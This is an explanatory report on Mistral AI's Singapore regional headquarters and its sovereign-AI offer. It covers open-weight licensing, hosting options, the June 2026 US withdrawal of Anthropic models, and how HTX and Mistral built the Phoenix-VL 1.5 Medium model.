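# Mistral's Asia-Pacific headquarters and science hub in Singapore

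## The announcement and the company behind it

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 20 November 2026 it opened an Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, where it plans to build what it calls sovereign AI and sell it to governments and manufacturers across the region. With sovereign AI, a state or organisation keeps control of the data, the model, the computers and the operation.

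As a regional headquarters, the office will host most of the 200 staff Mistral plans to have in Asia-Pacific by 2027, according to *Mistral AI opens regional HQ in Singapore, seeks to fill 200 roles* (Young, 2026). It will also serve as an "extended Science Hub", Mistral's name for a branch of its research organisation outside Paris. *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* (Ang, 2026) lists the public sector, high-tech manufacturing and robotics as the fields for the hub's models. Singapore's Economic Development Board, the government agency that courts foreign investors, gives the same three fields, according to IT之家's *法国人工智能企业Mistral AI在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制AI模型* (2026).

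*Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l’IA souveraine* (2026), in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, carries more of the company's own wording. It reports that the hub will develop, train and deploy specialised models suited to the operational needs and regulations of each country in the region. Mistral will recruit mainly in scientific research, engineering, applied AI and robotics. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wants Singapore to be the place that lets governments and companies across Asia-Pacific keep ownership of their infrastructure and their "intelligence", by which Mistral means the models.

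Mistral had run a Singapore office since January 2025, as Cher (2026) notes in *Mistral raises record 3 billion euros in Samsung-led round*, and by November it already had close to half of the planned 200 people in the region. The announcement made the existing office a headquarters, named it a science hub and set a hiring target.

Mistral's earlier work also differs widely across the three fields. In the public sector, it had worked with Singapore's defence laboratory and its public-safety technology agency well before the opening. Le Monde Informatique says those partnerships were among the first anywhere in which Mistral customised models for a client. In robotics, it had released one navigation model, in July 2026. In manufacturing, its best-known customers, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, are European.

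### Parameters, open weights and experts

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Software cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the developer's computers compare those probabilities with real text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the error is −log p, and the computers adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the average error. Developers measure almost everything in tokens, including how much text a model can take in at once and, usually, the price of using it.

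Who holds the file matters a great deal to a customer. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or on those of a cloud partner. The customer sends text, receives an answer and pays by the token. This is convenient and requires no special hardware. But the developer can change the model or retire it, and a government with authority over the developer can cut off access. In June 2026, for example, a US decision limited foreign access to two advanced models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

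Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, under the licence the developer sets. Nobody outside a ministry can switch off a copy in its data centre. But the ministry must buy the machines, keep them secure and install newer models, which a vendor would otherwise do.

A company may be able to download a model without having the right to build a product on it. Some licences allow any use, including commercial use, while others allow only research and require businesses to buy a separate commercial licence. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although the press and the industry often use the two interchangeably. Open-source software comes with the material needed to rebuild it, whereas a developer of open-weight models may publish the finished parameters but keep the training data and code private.

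Holding the weights lets a customer change them. In fine-tuning, engineers train a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as incident reports paired with good summaries of them. This changes the parameters slightly and produces a new file that performs the task better. Vendors of closed models often sell fine-tuning too, but the customer has to send them the examples, and the vendor usually keeps the resulting weights. With an open-weight model, the customer can do all the fine-tuning on its own premises. Continued pretraining is more intensive. Engineers train the base model on a large new body of text and images to add languages and knowledge.

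The size of a model now takes two numbers to describe. In an ordinary, "dense" model every parameter takes part in the processing of every token. A mixture-of-experts model works differently. Many of its layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, together with a small router. For each token x, the router computes a score for every expert and selects the few with the highest scores. Only those run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores: y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, where the E are the selected experts and the g their weights in the sum. ("Expert" is a slightly misleading word. Nobody assigns a subject to each one, and the division of labour emerges in training.)

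Mistral Large 3, for example, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion, or about 6%, are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Mistral Large 3 needs about 82 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 1.35 trillion. This saves a lot of computing time and electricity but no memory, because the router may choose any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. The weights take up 675 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and 1,350 gigabytes at two. A vendor can spread the hardware cost over thousands of users, but a government agency that wants its own private copy has to buy enough hardware for all 675 billion parameters, however few people use it.

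### Mistral's business and its investors

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch and Lample graduated from École Polytechnique, according to the school's article *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Lacroix studied at the École Normale Supérieure. According to IT之家, Mensch had been a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, while Lample, now chief scientist, and Lacroix, now chief technology officer, had worked at Meta on LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta released.

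Mistral lets people download some of its models, so it has to earn money from related products and services. Its law firm, Orrick (2026), describes both open-source and proprietary models, plus a chatbot called Le Chat. More than 125 corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and the bank HSBC, pay Mistral for models and for help deploying them, often on their own servers. For customers who would rather not own servers, Mistral runs the models itself. These customers can choose the region where Mistral processes their data, and a higher tier includes a contractual guarantee of uptime. Mistral also places engineers with customers.

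Mistral now also sells computing capacity. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. It is unusual for one of the largest cloud companies to pay an AI start-up for computing.

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft in September that the company was on track for $1 billion (about €860 million at that week's exchange rate) of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, with growth particularly in Asia and North America. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force at a given moment, so this figure is a year-end rate, not total revenue for 2026. Cher's newspaper, The Business Times, has also reported a 2026 revenue target of €1 billion or more, for a company of 1,000 employees. To reach that target, Mistral would need substantial one-off income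 on top of its recurring contracts.

Mistral has so far received far more money from investors than from customers. Orrick, which advised on every round, lists five totalling €5.79 billion: €105 million in June 2023, when the company was a few weeks old, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026.

Industrial companies were among the lead investors in the last two rounds. ASML led the 2025 round, which valued Mistral at €11.7 billion according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of chips and phones, led the 2026 round with the American investor PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund.

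That round valued Mistral at a little over €21 billion "post-money", meaning with the €3 billion of new cash included. Without that cash, investors valued the existing business at about €18 billion, roughly 54% more than a year earlier. 方 (2026), in *法國獨角獸 Mistral AI 設新加坡為亞太總部 擴編 200 人研發團隊*, reports that another investor, the German telecommunications group Deutsche Telekom, announced on 19 November 2026 that it would put in €100 million, the day before the Singapore opening. The sum is small next to the September round and equals less than half a percent of the company's valuation.

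In its press release on the September round, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), Mistral calls itself the only AI company in the world that builds open-weight models, the computing infrastructure they run on and the products that use them. This is hard to accept as written, because Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and runs one of Asia's largest cloud businesses. The claim is more plausible for Europe, where Mistral has no rival of similar size.

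In September, investors valued Mistral far below its American competitors. They valued Anthropic, which had not yet listed its shares, at $965 billion, about 40 times as much as Mistral, and OpenAI at $852 billion. In a comment beneath the release, StorageNewsletter's editors mention recent doubts about whether Mistral can stay among the leading AI companies and ask whether it can grow fast enough.

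Ownership matters to Mistral's sovereignty pitch because a customer who chooses the company to avoid dependence on one foreign power will want to know who might control it later. Fortune (2025) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Mensch said in January 2025 the company was "not for sale" and was working towards a stock-market listing. By September 2026, Bergqvist was describing a listing as an option, with no discussions under way. Mistral's shareholders include the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, but also Nvidia and several American venture capital firms.

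### Mistral in Singapore before the headquarters

Most of Mistral's public-sector work in Singapore runs through four bodies. The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) relies on the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) for procurement and engineering, and on DSO National Laboratories (DSO) for research. The fourth body, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), is a civilian agency under the Ministry of Home Affairs. It develops technology for the "Home Team", Singapore's collective name for the police, the civil defence force, the immigration and checkpoints authority and other domestic security services.

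The defence ministry came first, and it made the approach. Geoff Soon, who heads Mistral's revenue team for Asia-Pacific, told Ang that the ministry's message landed in a spam folder and that a phone call had to follow. The main dates are these:

- 2024: MINDEF contacts Mistral. (Soon remembers a company of 20 people, six months old, which would put the call nearer the end of 2023.)
- January 2025: Mistral opens its Singapore office.
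- March 2025: The partnership with MINDEF, DSTA and DSO becomes public.
- May 2025: HTX signs a contract with Mistral.
- November 2025: HTX and Mistral sign a memorandum of understanding on research into language models, robots, video and cybersecurity.
- 28 April 2026: HTX and Mistral sign a master agreement at a public-safety trade fair in Singapore.
- Spring 2026: Mistral strikes partner deals with the telecommunications group Singtel, its IT services company NCS, and the defence and engineering group ST Engineering.
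- 20 November 2026: Mistral opens the Asia-Pacific headquarters.

These agreements differ in weight. The defence partnership covers building models. Mistral AI's *MINDEF augments decision support capabilities with Mistral* (2026) describes fine-tuned Mistral models and new mixture-of-experts models meant to help the armed forces with tasks such as mission planning. The HTX agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which is usually a statement of intent. According to Lim's *HTX expands partnership with Mistral AI* (2025), it set out areas in which HTX and Mistral would do research and build specialised models together.

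The master agreement went further on what Mistral would supply. In its release, HTX (2026) lists infrastructure for running and fine-tuning models, a toolkit for software developers, and joint work on robots, video analysis and digital defence. HTX published neither a price nor a delivery date with it. It did have a finished product to show, however. At the same fair it unveiled Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, the most advanced member of the Phoenix family of models that it builds with Mistral for Singapore's public sector. (IT之家 dates that launch to June, but HTX's own announcement settles it as April.)

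The partner deals gave Mistral access to local computers and sales channels. Mitchell (2026), in *Mistral AI deepens Singapore push with HTX & Singtel*, names public services, education, healthcare, finance, logistics and manufacturing among the intended markets. The most concrete deal is with RE:AI, Singtel's AI cloud business, which has data centres in Singapore and in nearby Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. The two companies plan to use these centres to rent out computing power and ready-made AI services to banks, defence customers and other regulated users. They also agreed to set up a joint engineering centre in Singapore. Compare the Cloud's *Singtel's RE:AI and Mistral AI agree sovereign AI cloud deal for Singapore* reports that staff from both companies will develop and test uses such as customer-service chatbots and assistants for running telephone networks there.

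## What "sovereign AI" means in practice, control by control

*法國AI獨角獸Mistral插旗新加坡 設立亞太總部搶攻主權AI商機* (方, 2026) reports that Mistral divides sovereign AI into control of data, intelligence, compute and operations. "Intelligence" means the model, "compute" means the machines that run it, and "operations" means running the system day to day and deciding who may use it for what. A customer can control some of these without controlling the others. For example, a bank might keep every document in Singapore and still lose its chatbot because a company in California retired the model it depends on.

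Analysts define sovereignty differently. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, also counts four dimensions, but starts with where the data and computers are and who manages them. In its view, a failure in any one of the four breaks sovereignty, and an organisation that has only settled where its data is stored has addressed just one of them. McKinsey's *What is sovereign AI?* does not require a country to own the technology, but does expect it to keep full control "from the physical compute to the algorithmic logic". Taken literally, this would exclude almost every country, because very few have any control over the supply of advanced chips. A more useful test for each of Mistral's four controls is what the customer would still have if the supplier left.

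### Data

An agency that runs a model on its own machines can keep its documents, questions and training examples on its own premises. If Mistral runs the model, the data passes through Mistral's servers and the contract governs what happens to it there. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, Mistral's commercial terms let it use customer data to operate its services but not to train models. The exception is data from what Mistral calls Labs models, which it may use for training unless the customer switches on "zero data retention".

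Customers of the hosted service can choose to have their data processed in Europe or the United States, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Some data may still go to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Mistral offered no Asian region when it announced the choice of regions in August 2026, so a Singapore agency using the hosted service had to send its data to another continent.

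The agreement with Singtel's RE:AI is meant to close that gap. According to Compare the Cloud's *Singtel's RE:AI and Mistral AI agree sovereign AI cloud deal*, Singtel promises that RE:AI processes and stores data locally, under controls that satisfy governments and financial regulators. But two of the three planned sites, Johor and Batam, are outside Singapore, so a customer that wants its data to stay under Singapore law would have to specify the site in its contract.

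A customer that runs Mistral's commercial products on its own machines may still have to let Mistral inspect them. Mistral AI's terms for such products require a quarterly usage report and allow one audit a year, at ten business days' notice, during which the customer must open its premises and computer systems to Mistral or an outside auditor. Software vendors commonly ask for this to check that customers pay for what they use. A police or defence agency would presumably want to negotiate the audit clause.

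If the vendor cut the customer off, the customer would still have any documents it had stored itself, but it could not process them unless it also had a model.

### The model

Mistral supplies weights either under a public licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the file, or under a private contract. The difference matters most when Mistral and the user are in a dispute.

Mistral Large 3 is an example of the public kind. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and Mistral cannot revoke the licence as long as the user follows its terms. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that the weights are public, but found no information on the data used to train either the base model or the finished one. A customer can therefore run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

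Not all of Mistral's public licences are this generous. The weights of *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* are available under a "modified MIT" licence, which allows commercial use except by companies with large revenues. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that this was a departure from Apache 2.0. Mistral's licence for another model sets the limit at $20 million of monthly revenue across the whole company. Above that, a company has no rights to the model or anything built from it unless Mistral sells it a licence, which Mistral may refuse to do. Singtel's revenue would exceed such a limit many times over.

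Under a private contract, the customer gets the same kind of file but has more duties. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* treat the weights as highly confidential and require the customer to protect them as it protects its own secrets and to report any leak to Mistral immediately. Such a contract might end on terms like those in Mistral's research licence, which lets Mistral terminate if a user breaches it and then requires the user to delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. An agency that had spent a year training the model further would have to delete that work too.

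Phoenix belongs to the private kind. Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, say that HTX and Mistral started from a base checkpoint of Mistral Medium 3.1, meaning a saved copy of the model from before its training as an assistant. All the evidence indicates that Mistral never released that model openly:

- The documentation page for Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* labels the model "Premier" and offers no download.
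- Roboflow, a computer-vision company that lists models in a public directory, calls Medium 3.1 proprietary.
- Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page on its legal site, classes 3.1 as an update of Medium 3.0, which Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists as a closed-weights model.

Mistral let customers run the Medium 3 series themselves. When Medium 3 appeared, the software developer Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that it was proprietary but that customers could host it on four or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Mistral also invites customers, on its *Mistral Medium 1.0* page, to ask for the weights of that much older model. So HTX very probably has its base model under a contract that lets it run the model itself, possibly on better than standard terms.

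Mistral intends to offer governments in the region open-weight models that they can customise and run in their own environments, Le Monde Informatique reports. Its best-known model for a Singapore agency is slightly at odds with that pitch, because it was developed from a closed model. The first Medium 3 model with a public download, version 3.5, came out on 29 April 2026, the day after HTX and Mistral signed their master agreement.

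HTX's practical position is still strong because Mistral could not remotely disable a copy of Phoenix on HTX's machines. If the two fell out, or if a government ordered Mistral to end the contract, they would be disputing whether HTX was still allowed to use its copy. That dispute would not arise with an Apache-licensed model.

### Compute

Mistral AI says customers can run its models on their own premises, in a private section of a commercial cloud, or on machines that Mistral manages. The Singapore agreements add a local cloud and, for the most sensitive work, machines with no connection to outside networks.

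| Where the model runs | Who owns the machines | Who could stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud | Mistral or its hosting partner | Mistral, or a government with authority over it | Mistral's regions in Europe and the US |
| Private section of a commercial cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, or its government | A standard option for Mistral's customers |
| Local cloud | A domestic company | That company, or the government where the data centre stands | RE:AI |
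| Own data centre | The customer | The customer; a chip ban would block expansion and repairs | HTX's training cluster |
| Air-gapped cluster | The customer | The customer; updates arrive only by hand | The setting for which HTX designed Phoenix |

Control and work both increase down the table. In an air-gapped system, staff have to carry in every security fix, and the model cannot look anything up online. For this reason, Ray and colleagues trained Phoenix to hold its knowledge of Singapore's laws and institutions in its parameters, and tested it without web search.

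RE:AI comes in the middle. Singtel and Mistral plan a "multi-tenant" service, in which several customers share one pool of GPUs and software keeps their work separate. This should cost each customer less than a private cluster, because others can use the chips when one customer's staff go home. According to the companies' announcement, which appears in Pipeline's *RE:AI and Mistral AI Partner*, Mistral will supply models and software to Singtel and also use RE:AI's machines to offer its own cloud service, Mistral Compute, for internal use and to joint customers.

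Much of this was still a plan when Singtel and Mistral announced it in spring 2026. They described the data centres as "upcoming" and, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Mistral AI revs up expansion in Singapore with local partners*, said they "aspire to set up" a joint engineering centre, the Applied AI Centre of Excellence. The centre's pilot customer is Singtel's Singapore business, which will try out chatbots and assistants for network staff and a tool for evaluating network tenders. The companies also intend to recruit government agencies as early users, but they named none.

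HTX started with more American help than the word "sovereign" might suggest, since its May 2025 contract was with Microsoft as well as Mistral. According to Microsoft (2025), Mistral would contribute its expertise in training language models, help build Phoenix and install its own platform for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft itself would "anchor the technology platform and infrastructure" for the whole effort and fine-tune one of its own small models, Phi-4-multimodal, for the Home Team. Microsoft did not specify how much of this would run in its cloud and how much on HTX's premises.

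By the time of Phoenix-VL 1.5, a year later, HTX had substantial hardware of its own. Ray and colleagues carried out the continued pretraining on an on-premises cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips, and most of the later training on a separate cluster of Nvidia H100s. They also tested how fast Phoenix runs on HTX's own GPUs. HTX would still have these machines if Mistral or Microsoft withdrew, and would have them until they broke if Nvidia did.

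### Operations

Somebody has to install the system, monitor it for faults, update it and decide what users may ask it to do. When the vendor hosts the model, it does most of this work and sets the rules for use. ConductAtlas notes in a separate analysis that Mistral's usage policy does not cover its open-source models or models that customers run on their own infrastructure. An agency that hosts its own model therefore has to write its own policy. For Phoenix, HTX consulted the bodies concerned, drew up a policy document on how the model should behave, and tested the model against it.

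Security work shows why an agency might want to set those rules. Defenders often have to reproduce an attack to prove that a flaw is real, and closed models may refuse to help. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* reports results from a test in which a model must reproduce a known vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they declined the task. Mistral chose the example to suit its own product, and a model that helps defenders reproduce attacks will also help attackers. But the example does show a real limit on customers, since an agency cannot overrule a refusal that the vendor has trained into a hosted model.

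Control of operations depends above all on people. HTX said in 2025 that it wanted to be able to train language models from scratch and manage their deployment itself, and Ray and colleagues say a second reason for building Phoenix was to develop local expertise. Of the 27 core contributors they list, 19 work for HTX and eight for Mistral. HTX could therefore probably keep Phoenix running if Mistral left, but building its next model would be harder. Mitchell reports that Mistral is to provide infrastructure for running models under the 2026 master agreement, so HTX is expanding Mistral's role even as its own staff learn the work.

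### The withdrawal of June 2026

Until recently the danger of losing access overnight was mostly theoretical. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, recounts the episode and argues that the government has ended up with a licensing system in practice. It adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

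The interruption lasted 19 days and affected two models, so many customers could have switched to an older one. But on 12 June, customers in Singapore could not have known that it would be over by July, and they had no say in it.

Others had argued for national control on more general grounds. Three days before the withdrawal, Fortune (2026) reported that Daniela Braga, who runs the data marketplace Defined.ai, had told a conference that political instability was pushing countries towards "their own sovereign models, their own sovereign data". Braga also argued that Europe and the Middle East should act as counterweights so that the US and China are not the only ones controlling the most advanced AI. Defined.ai sells training data and would benefit if more countries trained their own models.

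Mistral argues in its Large 4 announcement that an organisation that loses a model during a cyberattack has a second security problem.

### An agency that loses its supplier overnight

Suppose a public-safety agency uses a language model to summarise 300 incident reports a day, and each summary saves an officer 15 minutes, for a total of 75 hours of work a day. Then the government of the model's developer orders the developer to stop serving foreign customers.

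If the agency uses a closed model on servers abroad, the tool stops at once. The agency still has its reports, and officers go back to summarising them by hand. Over 19 days, the length of the Anthropic withdrawal, this takes 1,425 hours. The agency may be able to switch to another vendor sooner, but it will have to get security clearance for the new service and adapt and test its instructions on the new model. If it had paid to fine-tune the old model, the fine-tuned weights are probably on the developer's servers, where the agency can't retrieve them.

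Now suppose the agency had downloaded a model under an open licence and was running it on GPUs rented from a local cloud such as RE:AI. The next morning the tool works as usual. The developer can no longer provide updates or support, but it cannot shut the model down. The agency does need to know exactly what it is renting, because if it had bought Mistral Compute, with Mistral as the operator and Singtel as the owner of the machines, the service might stop even though the hardware is in Singapore. The cloud company could also end the lease. The agency could then copy the weights to another provider within hours, but finding enough available GPUs might take much longer.

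With open weights on its own machines, the agency would notice little for months. It needs spare parts and staff who can fix faults without calling the vendor. Ray and colleagues kept at least one node (a group of GPUs that work as a unit) out of the main training runs, partly as a spare, and hardware problems interrupted the runs a few times. If the agency had received its weights under a private contract, as HTX appears to have done, the immediate work would be more legal than technical.

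The agency would pay for this protection every day, whether or not a supplier withdraws. With only 300 summaries a day, its own cluster would sit idle most of the time, so a rented local cloud would probably suit it better. An agency that handles secret material or runs many such tools might decide differently.

### Objections to the offer

A customer that leaves an American supplier for Mistral still depends on a foreign one. France and the European Union also have export controls, and Mistral can tighten its licences for new models, as it did with Medium 3.5. Mistral answers that open weights let customers inspect a model, adapt it and keep what they build. It has also started running other developers' open models on its platform, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so that customers can switch models without leaving the platform. This answer is good for a model under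 the Apache licence but weaker for one like Medium 3.1.

Singapore's approach to sovereignty has been to use several suppliers. HTX took on Microsoft and Mistral under the same contract, and the national AI research programme built its latest SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen, as Ang notes. Singapore officials also talk less about independence than Mistral does. When HTX signed the 2025 contract, its chief AI officer, Ang Chee Wee, spoke of making faster progress and freeing officers for more critical work. The Phoenix team has the modest aim of reducing reliance on closed models. IT之家 goes too far in calling Phoenix HTX's first "fully sovereign" model family, because it uses a proprietary French base and American chips.

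Dependence on Nvidia's chips is the hardest objection to answer. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors. It presented Mistral Compute as an alternative for countries that do not want to rely on American or Chinese providers, but promised the latest Nvidia designs in the same announcement. No public part of the Singapore programme avoids this dependence. The best reply is that losing chip supplies would take effect more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. An export ban would stop HTX from buying more GPUs and, in time, from replacing broken ones, but the GPUs already in its data centre would keep running. HTX would have months or years to adjust, whereas Anthropic's customers had no such time. Mistral's own remedy is to pool customers' long-term commitments to pay for computing capacity, but it plans to build that capacity in Europe.

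Downloaded weights also become outdated. Mistral deprecated Medium 3.1, the base of Phoenix, on 22 May 2026 and told customers to use Medium 3.5 for new work. Phoenix can take in about 131,000 tokens at once, Medium 3.5 about 256,000, and Large 4 a million. To get these improvements, HTX would have to repeat its own training on a newer base, and the first round of that training alone used a trillion tokens. Phoenix's knowledge of the law will also go out of date unless staff supply the model with new statutes as they appear.

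A customer with its own copy of a model's weights decides when to change versions. When Mistral retired Medium 1.0 in June 2025, users of the hosted version had to move whether or not the replacement suited them. A customer with the weights could keep using the old version, which may matter to an agency that has to test and approve every new version before officers can rely on it.

The last worries are cost and quality. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026 for organisations to run on their own servers. The model has a trillion parameters, so it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. An organisation that runs it alone pays for all of that memory, while users of a hosted service share the cost. Large 4 is also not the best model available. In a blind test that Mistral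 ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators rated the quality of models' code from 1 to 5. They gave Large 4 an average of 3.74, ahead of three Chinese open-weight models but well behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. Mistral's announcement also mentions a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5.

A specialised model can make up some of the difference. Phoenix answers questions about Singapore's laws and ministries better than open-weight models of similar size, although it trails the best of them in mathematics and science. Only testing can show whether that is a good trade for a particular job. Aragon Research's *Sovereign AI Surges with Mistral’s €3B Round* advises companies to compare sovereign models with commercial services before committing. It also recommends that organisations in regulated sectors keep the rest of their software separate from any one proprietary model. Under every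 arrangement described here, this would let an agency replace the model without rebuilding everything around it.

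## How Singapore's Phoenix model was built from a Mistral model

Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium accepts text and images and produces text. It has 123 billion parameters, and it is apparently a dense model, because HTX and Mistral give one parameter count for it but separate total and active counts for most of its rivals. They made it from a saved copy of Mistral Medium 3.1 in five stages, which the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* describes:

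| Stage | Tokens | What it adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | Regional languages, knowledge of Singapore | The model loses older skills |
| Long-context extension | 250 billion | Room for 131,072 tokens at once | Performance on short texts drops |
| Instruction tuning | About 16 billion | The behaviour of an assistant | The model copies its teacher's mistakes |
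| Singapore-specific training | 22 billion | Local sights, law and policy | Flawed captions or answers become "knowledge" |
| Preference training | 5 billion | Answers that people prefer | The model learns a faulty judge's tastes |

The first stage accounts for 77% of the tokens and the last three together for about 3%.

### Two generations of Phoenix

HTX and Mistral had already built a smaller model. According to Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026), they started training models together in March 2025, two months before they signed their contract. In the contract announcement, which Microsoft published, HTX described a version of Phoenix that had already been pretrained on ten languages and on material about the Home Team and Singapore. Singapore's digital minister, Teo, said in her speech *Launch of AI TechXplore* that HTX would launch Phoenix at that event.

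That model was almost certainly Phoenix 1.0 Small, which has 24 billion parameters and handles only text. In *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium*, an article on HTX's website, Giam (2026) dates the model's release to 2026. But the technical report cites a 2025 publication about it, so 2025 is more likely.

HTX unveiled the larger model at the public-safety fair in late April 2026, and the technical report followed in May. Giam's article appeared on 8 June, which may be why IT之家 dates the launch to June.

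### Why HTX put the knowledge in the weights

Developers can give a language model specialist knowledge in two main ways. One is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. The other is training the model on the documents until its parameters contain much of the same information. With retrieval, staff only have to replace a document to update the information, and users can check the source. Training costs far more, and nobody can look up where an answer came from.

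HTX chose training, which Mistral AI attributes to the lack of web search on air-gapped machines. This explanation is incomplete because a closed network can have its own search engine, and HTX could keep a copy of Singapore's statutes on a local server.

Ray and colleagues offer a better reason, which is that even with retrieval, a model needs accurate knowledge of its own to avoid making things up. A model that hasn't learned what a term means may search for the wrong thing or misread the passage it retrieves. The Home Team uses many such terms. HTX engineer Wang Jia Le says in *HTXplains* (Giam, 2025) that models on the market would probably not understand its jargon and procedures. According to the article, a firefighter researching a topic specific to Singapore's civil defence force, for example, would be unlikely to find the answer with a commercial chatbot.

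Giam goes further in a 2026 article and says that keeping knowledge in the weights makes answers more accurate and reliable. This is doubtful for the exact wording of a law. Phoenix scored 0.619 out of 1 on a measure of word overlap when HTX asked it to recite statutes from memory, so an officer who needs the precise text of an offence should still look it up.

### What went into the trillion tokens

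The team assembled a trillion tokens for continued pretraining, far fewer than a new model needs. In *Ministral 3*, a report on a family of small Mistral models, Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) say that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion. HTX avoided most of the expense of such training by starting from Mistral's model.

Multilingual text in 12 languages made up 53% of the collection, and image tokens from documents that mix pictures and text made up 11%. The team raised the share of Southeast Asian and neighbouring languages and looked for sources the base model had not been trained on.

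By default, the team used each source about once. It used essential or scarce material more often: Singapore's legislation up to four times, and some highly specialised collections more than that, after trial runs to see what helped. It took less from broad sources such as Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Repetition matters because specialised sources can be very small relative to the whole. If a country's laws came to 100 million tokens, they would make up 0.01% of a trillion-token collection when used once, and still only 0.04% when used four times. A model that sees the same passage too often may memorise it without learning to apply it, although HTX wants some memorisation of statutes.

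Before training, the team filtered the collection in several steps:

- It blocked web addresses associated with explicit or otherwise unwanted material, and ran classifiers over the text and images that remained.
- It removed garbled or badly formed text.
- It sorted documents by subject and rated their quality as low, medium or high, using classifiers it had trained itself. It then chose from the high-quality group.
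- It removed exact duplicates and near-duplicates.

The software finds near-duplicates by comparing compact signatures of documents to estimate their Jaccard similarity. This is the number of elements two documents have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two press releases contain 1,000 distinct short phrases between them and share 900, their similarity is 0.9. The software keeps only one of the two if their estimated similarity is above a set threshold.

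The last check was decontamination, which looks for test questions in the training data, because a model can score well on those by repeating a memorized answer. The team searched for runs of words that the training data shared with its own Singapore tests. This catches copied questions but can miss reworded ones.

### How replay limits forgetting

A model uses the same parameters for everything it can do, so each adjustment that improves its Malay may make its algebra slightly worse. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, calls it the main risk of continued pretraining.

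The usual remedy is replay, in which engineers mix some of the old training data into the new. If an adjustment damages an old skill, the error on the old examples rises, and training counteracts the change. Ray and colleagues used replay in every stage up to the Singapore-specific training. In instruction tuning, the replay data came to about 10% of the instruction data. They give no figure for the trillion-token stage, where the share probably mattered most. For comparison, *DACP* (2025), which adapted language models to summarise phone calls, used 25 billion tokens of replay and 25 billion of new material.

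Phoenix's replay data included part of the base model's original training data, which Mistral held. The DACP team drew its replay data from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. A substitute like this can preserve general skills, but it may not cover everything the base model learned. Knowing the original data also makes it easier to find sources the model has not seen. HTX therefore benefited from Mistral's training data and knowledge of it, which would be hard to get by downloading a public model.

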